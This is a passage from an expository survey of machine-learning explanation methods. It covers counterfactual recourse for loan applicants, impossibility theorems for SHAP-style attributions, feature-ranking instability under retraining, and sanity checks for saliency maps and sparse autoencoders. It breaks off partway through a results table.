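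The set A(x) contains only the actions open to this person. None of them changes age, a doctorate can be gained but not lost, and the number of credit cards stays a whole number. For a linear model, they list the permitted changes to each feature and pass the problem to an integer programming solver, which took less than a tenth of a second in their experiments. The solver returns either the easiest action or a proof that none exists. The search of Wachter and colleagues cannot prove that no action exists. If it returns a change of age, it may have missed a feasible change.

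Suppose illness prevents the refused applicant from getting a stable income. The only remaining action is to clear the missed payments, which leads to a score of 0.3, so the applicant has no recourse, and publishing the formula would not help. Ustun and colleagues point out that even a simple, fully transparent model can leave people without recourse if it uses features they cannot change.

A single answer may also suit the applicant badly when others would do. DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) present in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for k answers at once by minimising

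average prediction loss + λ₁ × average distance from the original − λ₂ × det(K)

K is a matrix of similarities between the answers. Its entry for answers i and j is 1/(1 + the distance between them), and its determinant, det(K), grows as the answers move apart. For two answers at distance D, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if the answers are identical and 0.75 if D = 1.

DiCE also replaces the squared error with a hinge loss. If a developer sets the desired output to 1, meaning certain approval, squared error penalises an input that scores 0.6, even though the bank already approves it. In the loan example, once λ passes about 6.7, the search would recommend both changes although a stable income is enough. The hinge loss falls to zero when the model's probability of the desired result reaches about 0.73, so raising the probability further does not reduce the loss. After the search,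 DiCE undoes small changes to numerical features as long as the decision stays the same. Users can fix features or limit their range.

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on four data sets covering bail, income and credit, using 500 random test cases. Nearly all its counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when they requested ten. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals from the next best method were duplicates or invalid. Because they were more diverse, DiCE's counterfactuals were further from the original inputs than those from methods that minimised distance alone. Validity also depends on the data. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) found that all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on German credit data, but only 68% to 99% were valid on hospital triage data.

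The changed input must also be realistic, not just close to the original. Wachter and colleagues note that their search is nearly the same calculation that researchers use to fool image classifiers, where changes too small to see produce a different label. The altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images, so a search for close counterfactuals could also return unrealistic cases. Limiting each feature to its range in the training data helps, but it still permits impossible combinations, such as a higher degree at a younger age. Mothilal and colleagues filter these out with rules about cause and effect. A stricter method is to choose only among real cases. One version of ElliCE, a method by Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), returns the nearest training example that meets its conditions. The advice then describes a real person, though that person may differ more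 from the original case than a made-up one would.

### When changing one feature changes others

The methods so far treat features as if a person could change one without affecting the rest. Causal recourse instead models the advice as an action that sets some features and changes others as a result. Suppose the bank raised its threshold to 0.7, and that people who find steady work then stop missing payments. An ordinary counterfactual would list two changes for the refused applicant, because a stable income alone gives 0.6. Causal recourse would recommend only finding steady work, since the applicant's payment record would then improve too and bring the score to 0.9.

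This requires a causal model. Wachter and colleagues deliberately did without one, because an accurate model of how measurements affect each other is hard to build and harder to explain to the public. A causal model is also unnecessary for one use they had in mind, checking one's file for mistakes, because a clerk's error in one entry doesn't change the others.

Data alone rarely show what causes what, which makes it hard to advise people on real actions. *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity* (Li, Sinnott and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a mortgage applicant whose savings may reduce their debt, or whose debt may prevent them from saving. If the applicant takes the easiest action under one assumption and the other turns out to be true, the bank refuses again. Changing savings and debt together takes a little more effort but leads to approval either way.

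Li and colleagues tested how far this approach extends in a simulation with 20 features, where 20 causal graphs (diagrams of which feature affects which) fitted the data equally well. When they required an action to succeed under every graph, their method found one for 341 of 1,000 people, and 251 of those actions worked in the simulated world. When they allowed failure under four of the graphs, it found actions for 436 people, but only 184 worked. All 436 had passed a fresh check against the fitted models, but an action could still fail because the four graphs it was allowed to fail on might include the true one.

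A strict requirement can also leave almost everyone without advice. In a partly simulated loan study, the strict method found an action for more than 90% of applicants if they could raise their savings directly. If they couldn't, it found one for 20% of applicants with four candidate graphs and 1.9% with eight. Requiring the action to work under only half of the eight graphs raised the 1.9% to about 20%.

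### When the model changes

A counterfactual is valid if the model gives the desired result on the changed input, and anyone who can query the model can check this. But the applicant needs the result to hold when they reapply, perhaps a year later.

Several changes may be equally small, and the search has no principled way to choose among them. If the bank approved loans at 0.3, the refused applicant could succeed by changing either income or payment history. Each change has a distance of 1, so the random starting point could determine which one the applicant hears about. An applicant told only about income might spend a year looking for work when clearing a debt would have been enough.

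Retraining can also invalidate advice that was correct when the bank gave it. Suppose new data lead the bank to lower the weight on stable income from 0.4 to 0.25. An applicant who has since found steady work now scores 0.45 and is refused again. If the applicant had also cleared the missed payments, the score would be 0.75. Advice that remains valid after this retraining therefore has to include both changes, although one was enough before.

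Robust recourse methods plan for such changes by seeking an input that does well even under the worst model in some set. In *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change*, Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) minimise the sum of the penalty for missing approval under the worst model and λ times the size of the applicant's change. The set contains every model whose coefficients differ from the current ones by at most α in total. For a linear model, the worst case changes a single coefficient by α. With d features, the algorithm can therefore solve 2d simple problems, one for raising and one for lowering each coefficient, and take the best answer.

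Kyaw and colleagues compared this algorithm on logistic regression models with ROAR, an earlier method that uses gradient steps and cannot guarantee the best answer. With one setting on small-business loan data, the average price was 0.04 for the new algorithm and 1.04 for ROAR. As λ shrank, ROAR eventually changed every feature, while the new algorithm changed at most one or two more than before. Some of the apparent price of robustness therefore came from poor optimisation. The price also depends on which set of model changes is considered. When every coefficient could shift by α at once, the price on neural networks was at least 18 times as high, although for neural networks the algorithm uses a linear approximation and loses its guarantee. A small α may also fail to cover the change that actually happens. When they tested the small-business advice on a model trained on later data, ROAR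 sometimes offered a better trade-off, possibly because the later model was much further from the original than α allowed for.

Even without new data, training can produce many models that are almost equally accurate but disagree about individuals. Researchers call these near-optimal models the Rashomon set. ElliCE approximates the set by an ellipsoid around the trained model's coefficients θ and accepts a changed input x′ only if

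θᵀx′ − √(2ε x′ᵀH⁻¹x′) ≥ t

The first term is the current model's score for x′, and t is the score needed for approval. The square root is the most that switching to another model in the ellipsoid could lower the score for x′. It depends on ε, the extra error a model may have and still count as near-optimal, and on H, which measures how steeply the error rises as the coefficients change. For neural networks, ElliCE applies the same formula to the last layer.

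Turbal and colleagues tested the recommendations in three ways: retraining networks from different random starts, adding random noise to a trained network's weights, and deliberately perturbing the weights to produce a varied set of accurate models. They counted a recommendation as robust only if following it produced the favorable outcome under every model in the test group. The table compares ElliCE with two earlier robust methods, T:Rex and ROAR, under retraining and deliberate perturbation.

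| Data | Method | Robust to retraining | Distance | Robust to perturbed weights | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit | ElliCE | 100% | 3.53 | 100% | 5.06 |
| FICO credit | T:Rex | 83% | 3.12 | 0% | 2.77 |
| Diabetes | ElliCE | 98% | 2.15 | 98% | 3.22 |
| Diabetes | ROAR | 86% | 1.86 | 31% | 1.86 |

The applicant has to make larger changes to get this reliability. In the test with perturbed weights on the credit data, ElliCE's counterfactuals were 83% farther from the applicant than T:Rex's. Turbal and colleagues prove that for linear models the distance always grows with ε, so better algorithms cannot remove the trade-off. Perturbed weights are a harsher test than most applicants will face, and the extra distance was much smaller when the lender only retrained on similar data. ElliCE's guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, and a model trained after an economic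 shock could lie outside it.

### When the change fools the model

Using census data, Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on a model that predicted a low income for a single 22-year-old woman. Some of the counterfactuals DiCE generated included getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more. These counterfactuals were valid because the model predicted a high income for the changed inputs, but getting married would not have raised her salary.

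*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when many people follow advice like this. Suppose a company screens software engineers with a model that has learned to favour a master's degree and frequent activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers. GitHub activity is an effect of being a good engineer, and applicants can fake it with tools that post changes automatically. If enough do, activity stops predicting skill, the retrained model gives it no weight, and the people who followed the advice face rejection again. König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if it still works after the company retrains the model on data that include the people who followed it.

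Causal recourse does not solve this problem, because it still aims at the model's decision. It looks for the cheapest action a such that

P(the model approves | x, do(a)) ≥ t

where do(a) means carrying out the action and t is the required probability. Improvement-focused recourse, which König and other colleagues had proposed earlier, changes the condition to

P(the person is qualified | x, do(a)) ≥ t

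Under this condition, faking GitHub activity does not count, because it leaves the applicant's qualification where it was.

König and colleagues compared the methods in five simulated settings and one based on real college admissions data, each with one cause and one effect of the outcome. They made the effect easier to change than the cause, so ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse always recommended changing the effect. They then retrained the model on a mixture of earlier applicants and people who had followed the advice. In the college setting, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% for ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse. It did not change for improvement-focused recourse in any setting, but the applicants whose acceptance lasted had made the harder change. The experiment shows how much damage advice to change the effect can do, but it doesn't measure how often such damage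 occurs.

Advice that makes people more qualified can still fail them once the model is updated. König and colleagues construct a case in which the model accepts everyone with a degree, 55% of whom are qualified, and rejects people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity. The rejected group has little autonomy, which also matters for the job but isn't measured, so if they all earn degrees, only about 18% become qualified. Once they make up a fifth of the training data, the best updated model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who would have been accepted before. König and colleagues prove that improvement-focused recourse avoids this problem under certain assumptions about the unmeasured causes, and it did so in all their experiments. However, it needs a causal model of the outcome, which few lenders or employers have.

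### When applicants compete

Advice can also fail when the model stays the same. If a programme has a fixed number of places, the score needed for admission depends on who else applies. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (Ceccon, Radanović and colleagues, 2025) simulates this situation. In each round, new candidates arrived, those with the highest scores won places, and the rest received advice. Some gave up, some failed to make the changes, and others returned after a delay. The usual approach advises people to reach the last round's threshold. Only about 40% of those who did so and reapplied got in, because other rejected candidates had also improved and new candidates had arrived.

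Ceccon and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with rewards, to train one system to choose a higher target score and another to recommend changes to reach it. The first earned rewards for reliability, the share of people accepted after fully carrying out the advice, and for feasibility, the share of recently rejected people who managed to carry it out and reapply. The second earned rewards for coming close to the target score and for keeping the changes easy. The method could reach a reliability of 95%, and at high reliability it achieved better feasibility than adding a fixed safety margin to the last threshold.

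The higher target still made the advice harder to follow. Feasibility fell as the researchers extended the guarantee from one round to five, most sharply where changes were difficult to make. The reliability score covers only people who manage to carry out the advice, so it can be high even when most rejected people never benefit. When the number of places is fixed, every reapplicant who gets in also displaces someone else.

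## What does a correct explanation prove about the model?

When an explanation method's sampling is exact and its formula is right, the reader still has to infer something from the result, usually how the model would respond to a different input. That inference can be wrong even for a very small model.

Suppose a model has one input, x, and outputs 2x. We want to explain its prediction at x = 3, using a baseline that gives equal weight to the inputs 1 and 5. The average baseline output is (2 + 10)/2 = 6, and the prediction is also 6. Completeness requires the attributions to sum to the difference between these two values, so the only feature gets 0, even though the output rises by 2 for every unit increase in x. The table compares this model with two others that each join their points with straight lines.

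| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Attribution at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Zigzag | 2 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Late drop | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

The zigzag model has the same attribution as 2x even though it falls around x = 3, while the late-drop model has a different attribution even though it is identical to 2x from 1 to 4. An attribution of 0 does prove that the average baseline output equals the prediction, but few readers want to know that.

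### No better than guessing

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in general. They treat the reader as someone running a hypothesis test. The reader picks a feature and a window that extends a distance δ on either side of its current value, and has two rival hypotheses about the model's behaviour in that window, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The reader sees only the attributions and uses some rule, possibly a random one, to keep or reject the first hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the rival is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. For every complete and linear method, including SHAP and integrated gradients, and for every rule,

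specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A reader who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin gets 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attributions can do better than chance.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. The first is that some of the baseline lies outside the window, and a single training example there is enough. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that continue any behaviour inside the window with connected straight pieces outside it. Large enough neural networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, can represent all such functions. Linear models cannot, and a reader who knows that the model is linear can usually work out the coefficient from an attribution.

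The proof generalises the table using models that depend only on the chosen feature. For these models, linearity and completeness give every other feature an attribution of zero, and give the chosen feature the prediction minus the average baseline output. Raising or lowering the function outside the window changes that average, so the chosen feature can have any attribution, whatever the model's behaviour inside the window. A model that rises inside the window and one that falls there can therefore have identical attributions, and no rule that uses only the attributions can tell them apart.

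A positive attribution therefore does not prove that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero attribution does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that drew the second conclusion, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

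The gradient does better on very local questions. At x = 3 it is 2 for the first model in the table and −2 for the zigzag. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that in a small enough window the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at this however small the window, because they also depend on what the model does at distant baseline inputs. But the gradient at x = 3 does not show that the late-drop model falls after x = 4.

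Their remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model. To find out whether a higher x would raise the output, run the model at a higher x. For the question of whether a model responds to a feature at all, they give a test that tries n random values and looks for a response. It never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where ε is the smallest response that matters and L is a limit on how fast the output can change. The limit is necessary because a response of a given size must then extend over a minimum width, which random queries will eventually hit. With L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% response, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. For ten features that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the test needs roughly 20,000 queries to exceed 90%. Direct querying is thus cheap for one narrow question and expensive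 for a broad one, and someone has to know L.

### Right here, wrong elsewhere

An explanation can also describe the model well near one input and badly at others. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box. They differ only in the neighbourhood they use and how they measure error.

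Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. In their "no free lunch" theorem, Han and colleagues prove that, however well a linear explanation fits one neighbourhood, there is another in which its worst error is at least d. In the loan model, the formula 0.2 + 0.4A + 0.1B is exact for three of the four applicants but gives 0.7 instead of 0.9 for the applicant with both qualities. Another linear formula could spread the error more evenly, but the sizes of the four errors must add up to at least 0.2, the size of the interaction term, so at least one error must be 0.05 or more.

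If the black box is linear, d is zero and one explanation can be correct for every input. Han and colleagues use this idea as a test for choosing a method. If the black box belongs to the class of simple models used for explanations, the method should recover it exactly. Their theorem is weaker than Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem because the error may occur far from the input the reader cares about.

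### What an explanation rules out

Both theorems concern attributions. Günther and colleagues study local explanations more broadly and ask whether the recipient learns anything about the model's other predictions. They start from the set of models the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. After learning the prediction and explanation for one input, the recipient can rule out models that would have predicted something else or received a different explanation.

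They call the explanation informative if this last step restricts what the model might predict elsewhere. More precisely, if we draw a random sample of other inputs, the explanation must have a probability above zero of ruling out a combination of predictions on them that was possible before. This is a low bar, since ruling out a combination of predictions in a tiny region around the original input is enough.

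Suppose a model's output at x = 3 is 6 and its gradient there is 2. If we otherwise know only that the model is differentiable, it could bend sharply just after 3, so the output at 3.01 could be anything. Now suppose we also know that the gradient changes by at most 1 for each unit of x. Between 3 and 4 the gradient must then stay between 1 and 3, which puts the output at x = 4 between 7.5 and 8.5. The same gradient now limits the possible outputs at other inputs because we know more about the model.

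Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model must be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slope | A function with limits on its slope and on how fast the slope changes |
| Interventional SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
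| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth or any continuous function | A tree of limited depth |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | A tree of any depth or any continuous function |

The SHAP values for an input depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with it. A deep tree can put each sampled input in its own tiny branch and predict anything there without changing the SHAP values. A tree of depth K has at most 2ᴷ different outputs, so it can't give every input in a large enough sample its own branch. The negative result also covers models that add up a separate deep tree for each feature, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in that case. An applicant might learn exactly what an income of £30,000 contributed but nothing about what £31,000 would contribute.

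A counterfactual such as "you would have got the loan on £45,000" proves what the model would predict for one other input. If the recipient also knows that it is the nearest counterfactual, it proves that any smaller change would still have led to a refusal. However, most search methods cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest one.

Collecting more explanations does not help, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them. These results depend on a strict definition that counts only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. Someone who saw a thousand similar explanations might reasonably think some models more likely than others, but Günther and colleagues leave that kind of reasoning to future work. They accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for debugging or exploring data. For high-stakes decisions, they recommend supplementing the explanation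 with facts about the model, such as its complexity or how stable its gradient is near the input.

### Rankings that change with retraining

Practitioners often combine local explanations into a global ranking of features, usually by averaging the absolute SHAP values over a data set. As Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) note in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, they then typically discard the features with small averages. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, show that correlated features can make such a ranking depend on the random seed used in training. They consider three requirements:

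- **Faithful:** if a model's attributions are higher for one feature than for another, the ranking puts that feature first.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that retraining might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of features, without ties. (This has nothing to do with the completeness of Shapley values.)

Suppose a bank's data include both annual income and the ratio of debt to income, which are strongly correlated. The model relies more on income when trained with one random seed and more on the debt ratio when trained with another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say income. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, so income would also come first for the model that relies more on the debt ratio, which is unfaithful to that model. No ranking can therefore be complete, stable and faithful to both models.

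The proof relies mainly on the assumption that retraining can reverse the order of the two features. Caraker and colleagues argue that it can if the features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training algorithm is random and has no built-in preference between them. Each order should then occur half the time. In their tests on breast cancer data, two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%.

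Correlation between features does not by itself make their ranking unstable, although the paper's subtitle says that no ranking is possible "under collinearity". In data from the lender Lending Club, the researchers found three correlated pairs of features but no instability, because one feature in each pair was clearly more important. Instability also requires a source of randomness. XGBoost without random subsampling produced the same ranking for every seed, but the ranking became unstable again when the model was trained on different subsets of the rows.

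To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for data sets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest.

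Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound because testing 20 models will often miss a pair whose true rate is near 10%. But they also calculate that a pair with a true rate of only 5% has a 7.5% chance of crossing the threshold. In a data set with hundreds of correlated pairs, this error has many chances to occur, so the figure could also be too high. The survey is stronger evidence that instability is common than that the exact figure is right.

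Even one unstable pair can matter if it is at the top of the list. In a simulation of 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, the researchers trained 25 models and compared the main reason for each refusal across them. For 43% of the 6,602 refused applicants, the main reason depended on the model. Salary and bonus swapped places most often.

Their proposed remedy, DASH, gives up completeness. An analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, averages each feature's importance across them, and reports a tie when the averages are too close to separate. In tests on artificial data, the flip rate within correlated groups was 16% to 19% for single models and 3% to 4% for averages of 25 models. Closely matched features need more models. For the two tumour measurements, averaging 25 models only reduced the flip rate from 45% to 30%.

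An averaged ranking shows which features the training procedure tends to rely on, and these may differ from the features used by the particular model that refused an applicant. When the explanation must describe that model, Caraker and colleagues recommend reporting its own SHAP values with a warning about instability. Another option is to score correlated features as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for attributions to groups.

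Caraker and colleagues checked 305 theorems and lemmas with the proof assistant Lean, which also exposed two contradictions in their original axioms. The impossibility result needs no axioms beyond the assumption that retraining can reverse the order. Other results rest on up to 16 axioms, some of which idealise how boosted trees choose their splits. The Lean check shows that the conclusions follow from these axioms, but not that XGBoost satisfies them. For example, the axioms imply that if two features have correlation ρ, the dominant one gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times the importance of the other. At ρ = 0.9 the predicted ratio is 5.3, but the measured ratio was about 2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three. The proof that averaging gives interchangeable features exactly equal importance also uses these axioms, and assumes that each feature dominates in the same number of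 models.

### When similar people need opposite advice

People who want recourse might expect an explanation to point towards a change that works, and they might expect nearly identical people to get nearly identical explanations. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) prove in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no method can do both. They call the second property robustness, but it concerns small changes in the input, whereas the robust recourse methods of the previous section guard against changes in the model.

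In one example, a website accepts a profile picture only if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. The model's score is the square of the difference between their average brightness levels. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods all gave flat explanations, and following them would not have changed the score. But the user could have fixed the picture by making the background darker.

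A one-feature version shows that the squaring causes the problem. Suppose the model is f(x) = x², and each person can change x by up to 2 and wants to raise the output by at least 1. We interpret a negative attribution as "lower x" and a positive one as "raise x".

- Below x = −0.75, only lowering x works, so the arrow must be negative.
- Above x = 0.75, only raising x works, so the arrow must be positive.
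- In between, either direction works, so the arrow may be negative or positive but not zero.

If the arrow changes smoothly with x, it has to pass through zero somewhere in the middle, where a person who could have succeeded by moving in either direction gets no advice. If it never equals zero, it has to jump, and two almost identical people get opposite advice. The general theorem is that for almost any definition of a successful change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method both provides recourse and varies smoothly.

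Methods differ in which of these conflicting requirements they fail to meet. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, vary smoothly and therefore sometimes fail to provide recourse. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse if any is within reach, but it can change abruptly after a small change in the input. For example, at the centre of a circular region of refusals, every direction is equally good, and people on either side of the centre are told to move in opposite directions.

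The conflict disappears when the approved inputs form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside it. The nearest counterfactual then both works and varies smoothly, as it does for linear classifiers. For other models, Fokkema and colleagues suggest returning all the directions that work, so that neighbours receive overlapping sets of options. When only one direction can be given, they would put recourse ahead of robustness, which seems right because an applicant gains more from advice that works than from advice that resembles a neighbour's.

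### Do the theorems apply to typical models?

One could reply that the theorems describe worst cases. Training does not pick at random from all the functions a network can represent, so the models people use may be far less erratic than the zigzag.

Bilodeau and colleagues accept that their main theorem leaves this possibility open, but they offer two kinds of evidence against it. The first is an average over very simple models of the form axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution. For certain baselines, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the model's slope there between 25% and 50% of the time. Such models aren't used in practice, so the second kind of evidence matters more.

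They trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. Five were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the origin of wines, and three were collections of small images. For 20 test examples per data set, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction and recorded the network's output. They then checked whether the attributions could predict which direction gave the higher output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tables, but no method did on the images.

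These were ordinary trained networks, so contrived functions cannot have caused the failures. The image result is weaker evidence, however, because the researchers tested single pixels, and few people ask what a single pixel does. The success of the gradient methods on tables also partly supports the reply. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that those networks had learned fairly simple functions, which a local slope describes well. They add that users cannot know in advance whether a method will work on a given task without strong additional knowledge of the data and the model.

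The reply is weakest against the result about retraining, because the survey measured ordinary models on ordinary data. Users can also check their own case by training five models and testing whether the order of each correlated pair stays the same, as Caraker and colleagues recommend. The reply is harder to judge against the recourse theorem. Exact ties between directions are rare, but the theorem also affects everyone close to a tie, and Fokkema and colleagues do not estimate how many people that is in practice.

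Applied to the results of Günther and colleagues, the reply means that the model is simpler than it might have been. If that is true and the recipient knows it, the positive theorems among those results may apply and the explanation does carry information. But someone has to establish that the particular model is simpler, for example by limiting the depth of a tree or measuring how quickly the gradient changes. An applicant who receives only a list of SHAP values cannot tell whether anyone has done this.

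## Do explanations pass tests where the right answer is known?

Anyone can check an explanation of the loan model against its formula, but this check is impossible for most models because nobody knows the true reasons for their predictions.

Researchers deal with this by creating cases where they know at least part of the answer. They scramble a network, which should change any explanation of what it learned. They delete the inputs an explanation ranks highest and check whether a newly trained model does worse. They also plant a flaw in a model and check whether the explanation exposes it. The best-known tests date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers, but researchers have since repeated the scrambling test on newer models, including language models.

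### Scrambling the model

A saliency map shows an image's attributions as a picture in which brighter pixels matter more. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) computed such maps for trained networks, then replaced each network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change a great deal. The networks were Inception v3, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, and smaller ones that recognised handwritten digits or items of clothing.

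Plain gradients and Grad-CAM maps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's layers. Guided Backprop, which computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, did not change however many layers they scrambled. Neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop and Grad-CAM maps together. A developer using either method to find a bug could therefore get the same picture from a working network and from one that had learned nothing. The pictures still look convincing because they closely resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model, and edges often follow the outline of the object in the photo.

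The bird in one test photo stayed recognisable in the integrated gradients map after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, although the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once. A four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose the pixel values are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the baseline is black, and a linear model has weights 3, −1, 2 and 5. Each attribution is the pixel's value times its weight, so the attributions are 3, −1, 0 and 0. With random weights of −2, 4, 1 and −3, they become −2, 4, 0 and 0. Both signs have flipped, but a map that shows only the size of the attributions still highlights the first two pixels, because a black pixel gets zero whatever its weight.

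Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly labelled images until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Accuracy on new images was at chance. Gradients changed substantially compared with those of networks trained on the true labels, but Guided Backprop still gave positive relevance to most of a handwritten digit, and the digit's shape remained clearly visible in the integrated gradients maps.

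Sarpong and Commey call these checks necessary but not sufficient. A method that used the model's weights only to seed a random number generator would easily pass them, even though its output would explain nothing about the model.

A failure can also depend on how one measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) ran the test on a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, with a built-in explanation. After complete scrambling, the old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means the same pattern. But the most important tenth of the image patches overlapped by only 10.9%, about what we would expect by chance. Smooth maps made of positive numbers tend to have a high cosine similarity even when they highlight different places.

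*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found that scrambling the last three layers of an older image network left the pixel ranking from a method called SplitLRP almost exactly the same, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The earlier layers, however, kept their learned weights. *Playing the network backward* (2026) cites earlier work showing that similarity can stay deceptively high when scrambling starts at the output, because some structure from the input survives. Results from *GeoXplain* (2026), a tool for explaining AI weather models, fit this account. The attributions for a model called Aurora weakened as the researchers scrambled more of it, and collapsed completely for every method once the scrambling reached the layers that read the input. High similarity after partial scrambling is therefore weaker evidence against a method than high similarity after complete scrambling.

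### The same test on language models

Researchers who study language models often explain the activations instead of the inputs. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. A language model then reads passages where a pattern is active and describes it, for example as "legal terminology". Researchers score the description by testing how well a language model can use it to identify which words in other passages activated the pattern.

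In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and on copies with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the autoencoders' features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The gap between trained and random models was larger for the smallest models. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the researchers replaced each word's input numbers with fresh random noise.

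The descriptions of the random models may well have been accurate. A random network still receives real words, and its activations differ from word to word, so an autoencoder can find a pattern that responds to a single word. Such a pattern is easy to describe correctly. Heap and colleagues found that patterns from the random copies tended to respond to one word or a few, while patterns from the trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The score measures whether a description fits a pattern, so a high score does not show that the model learned the pattern in training.

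Other measures better separate normal models from random ones. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders trained on a normal Pythia model did significantly better than those trained on a random one on most measures that use labelled data. Part of the gap may have come from the models themselves, because a simple classifier that read the activations without an autoencoder was also more accurate on the normal model (94% against 84%).

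In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known patterns, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. When some patterns were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true patterns, almost all of them among the most common, and the best type recovered 43%. An autoencoder can thus reproduce activations fairly well using mostly the wrong patterns.

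They then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some parts of the autoencoders at or near random starting values. Descriptions from these restricted autoencoders scored 0.87, against 0.90 for normal ones, and edits to the model's behaviour worked about equally well (0.73 against 0.72). These scores therefore cannot be used to measure how much normal autoencoders find. The restricted autoencoders could still learn in their other parts, so the comparison does not show that normal ones find nothing.

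### Removing the important inputs and retraining

If an explanation ranks pixels correctly by importance, deleting the top-ranked ones should lower the model's accuracy. But accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with a constant colour, and accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A network trained from scratch on photos damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop did not come from lost information.

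Their test, called ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains the network every time. For every image in the training and test sets, the researchers rank the pixels with the explanation method and replace the top-ranked share with the average colour. They then train five new networks on the damaged images and average their accuracy. A good ranking should lower accuracy more than a random one does. They also ran the reverse test, keeping only the top-ranked pixels, where a good ranking should preserve accuracy. These are some of their results on ImageNet:

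| Ranking method | Accuracy with top 90% removed (lower is better) | Accuracy with only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 63.60% |
| Edge filter | 65.94% | 65.79% |
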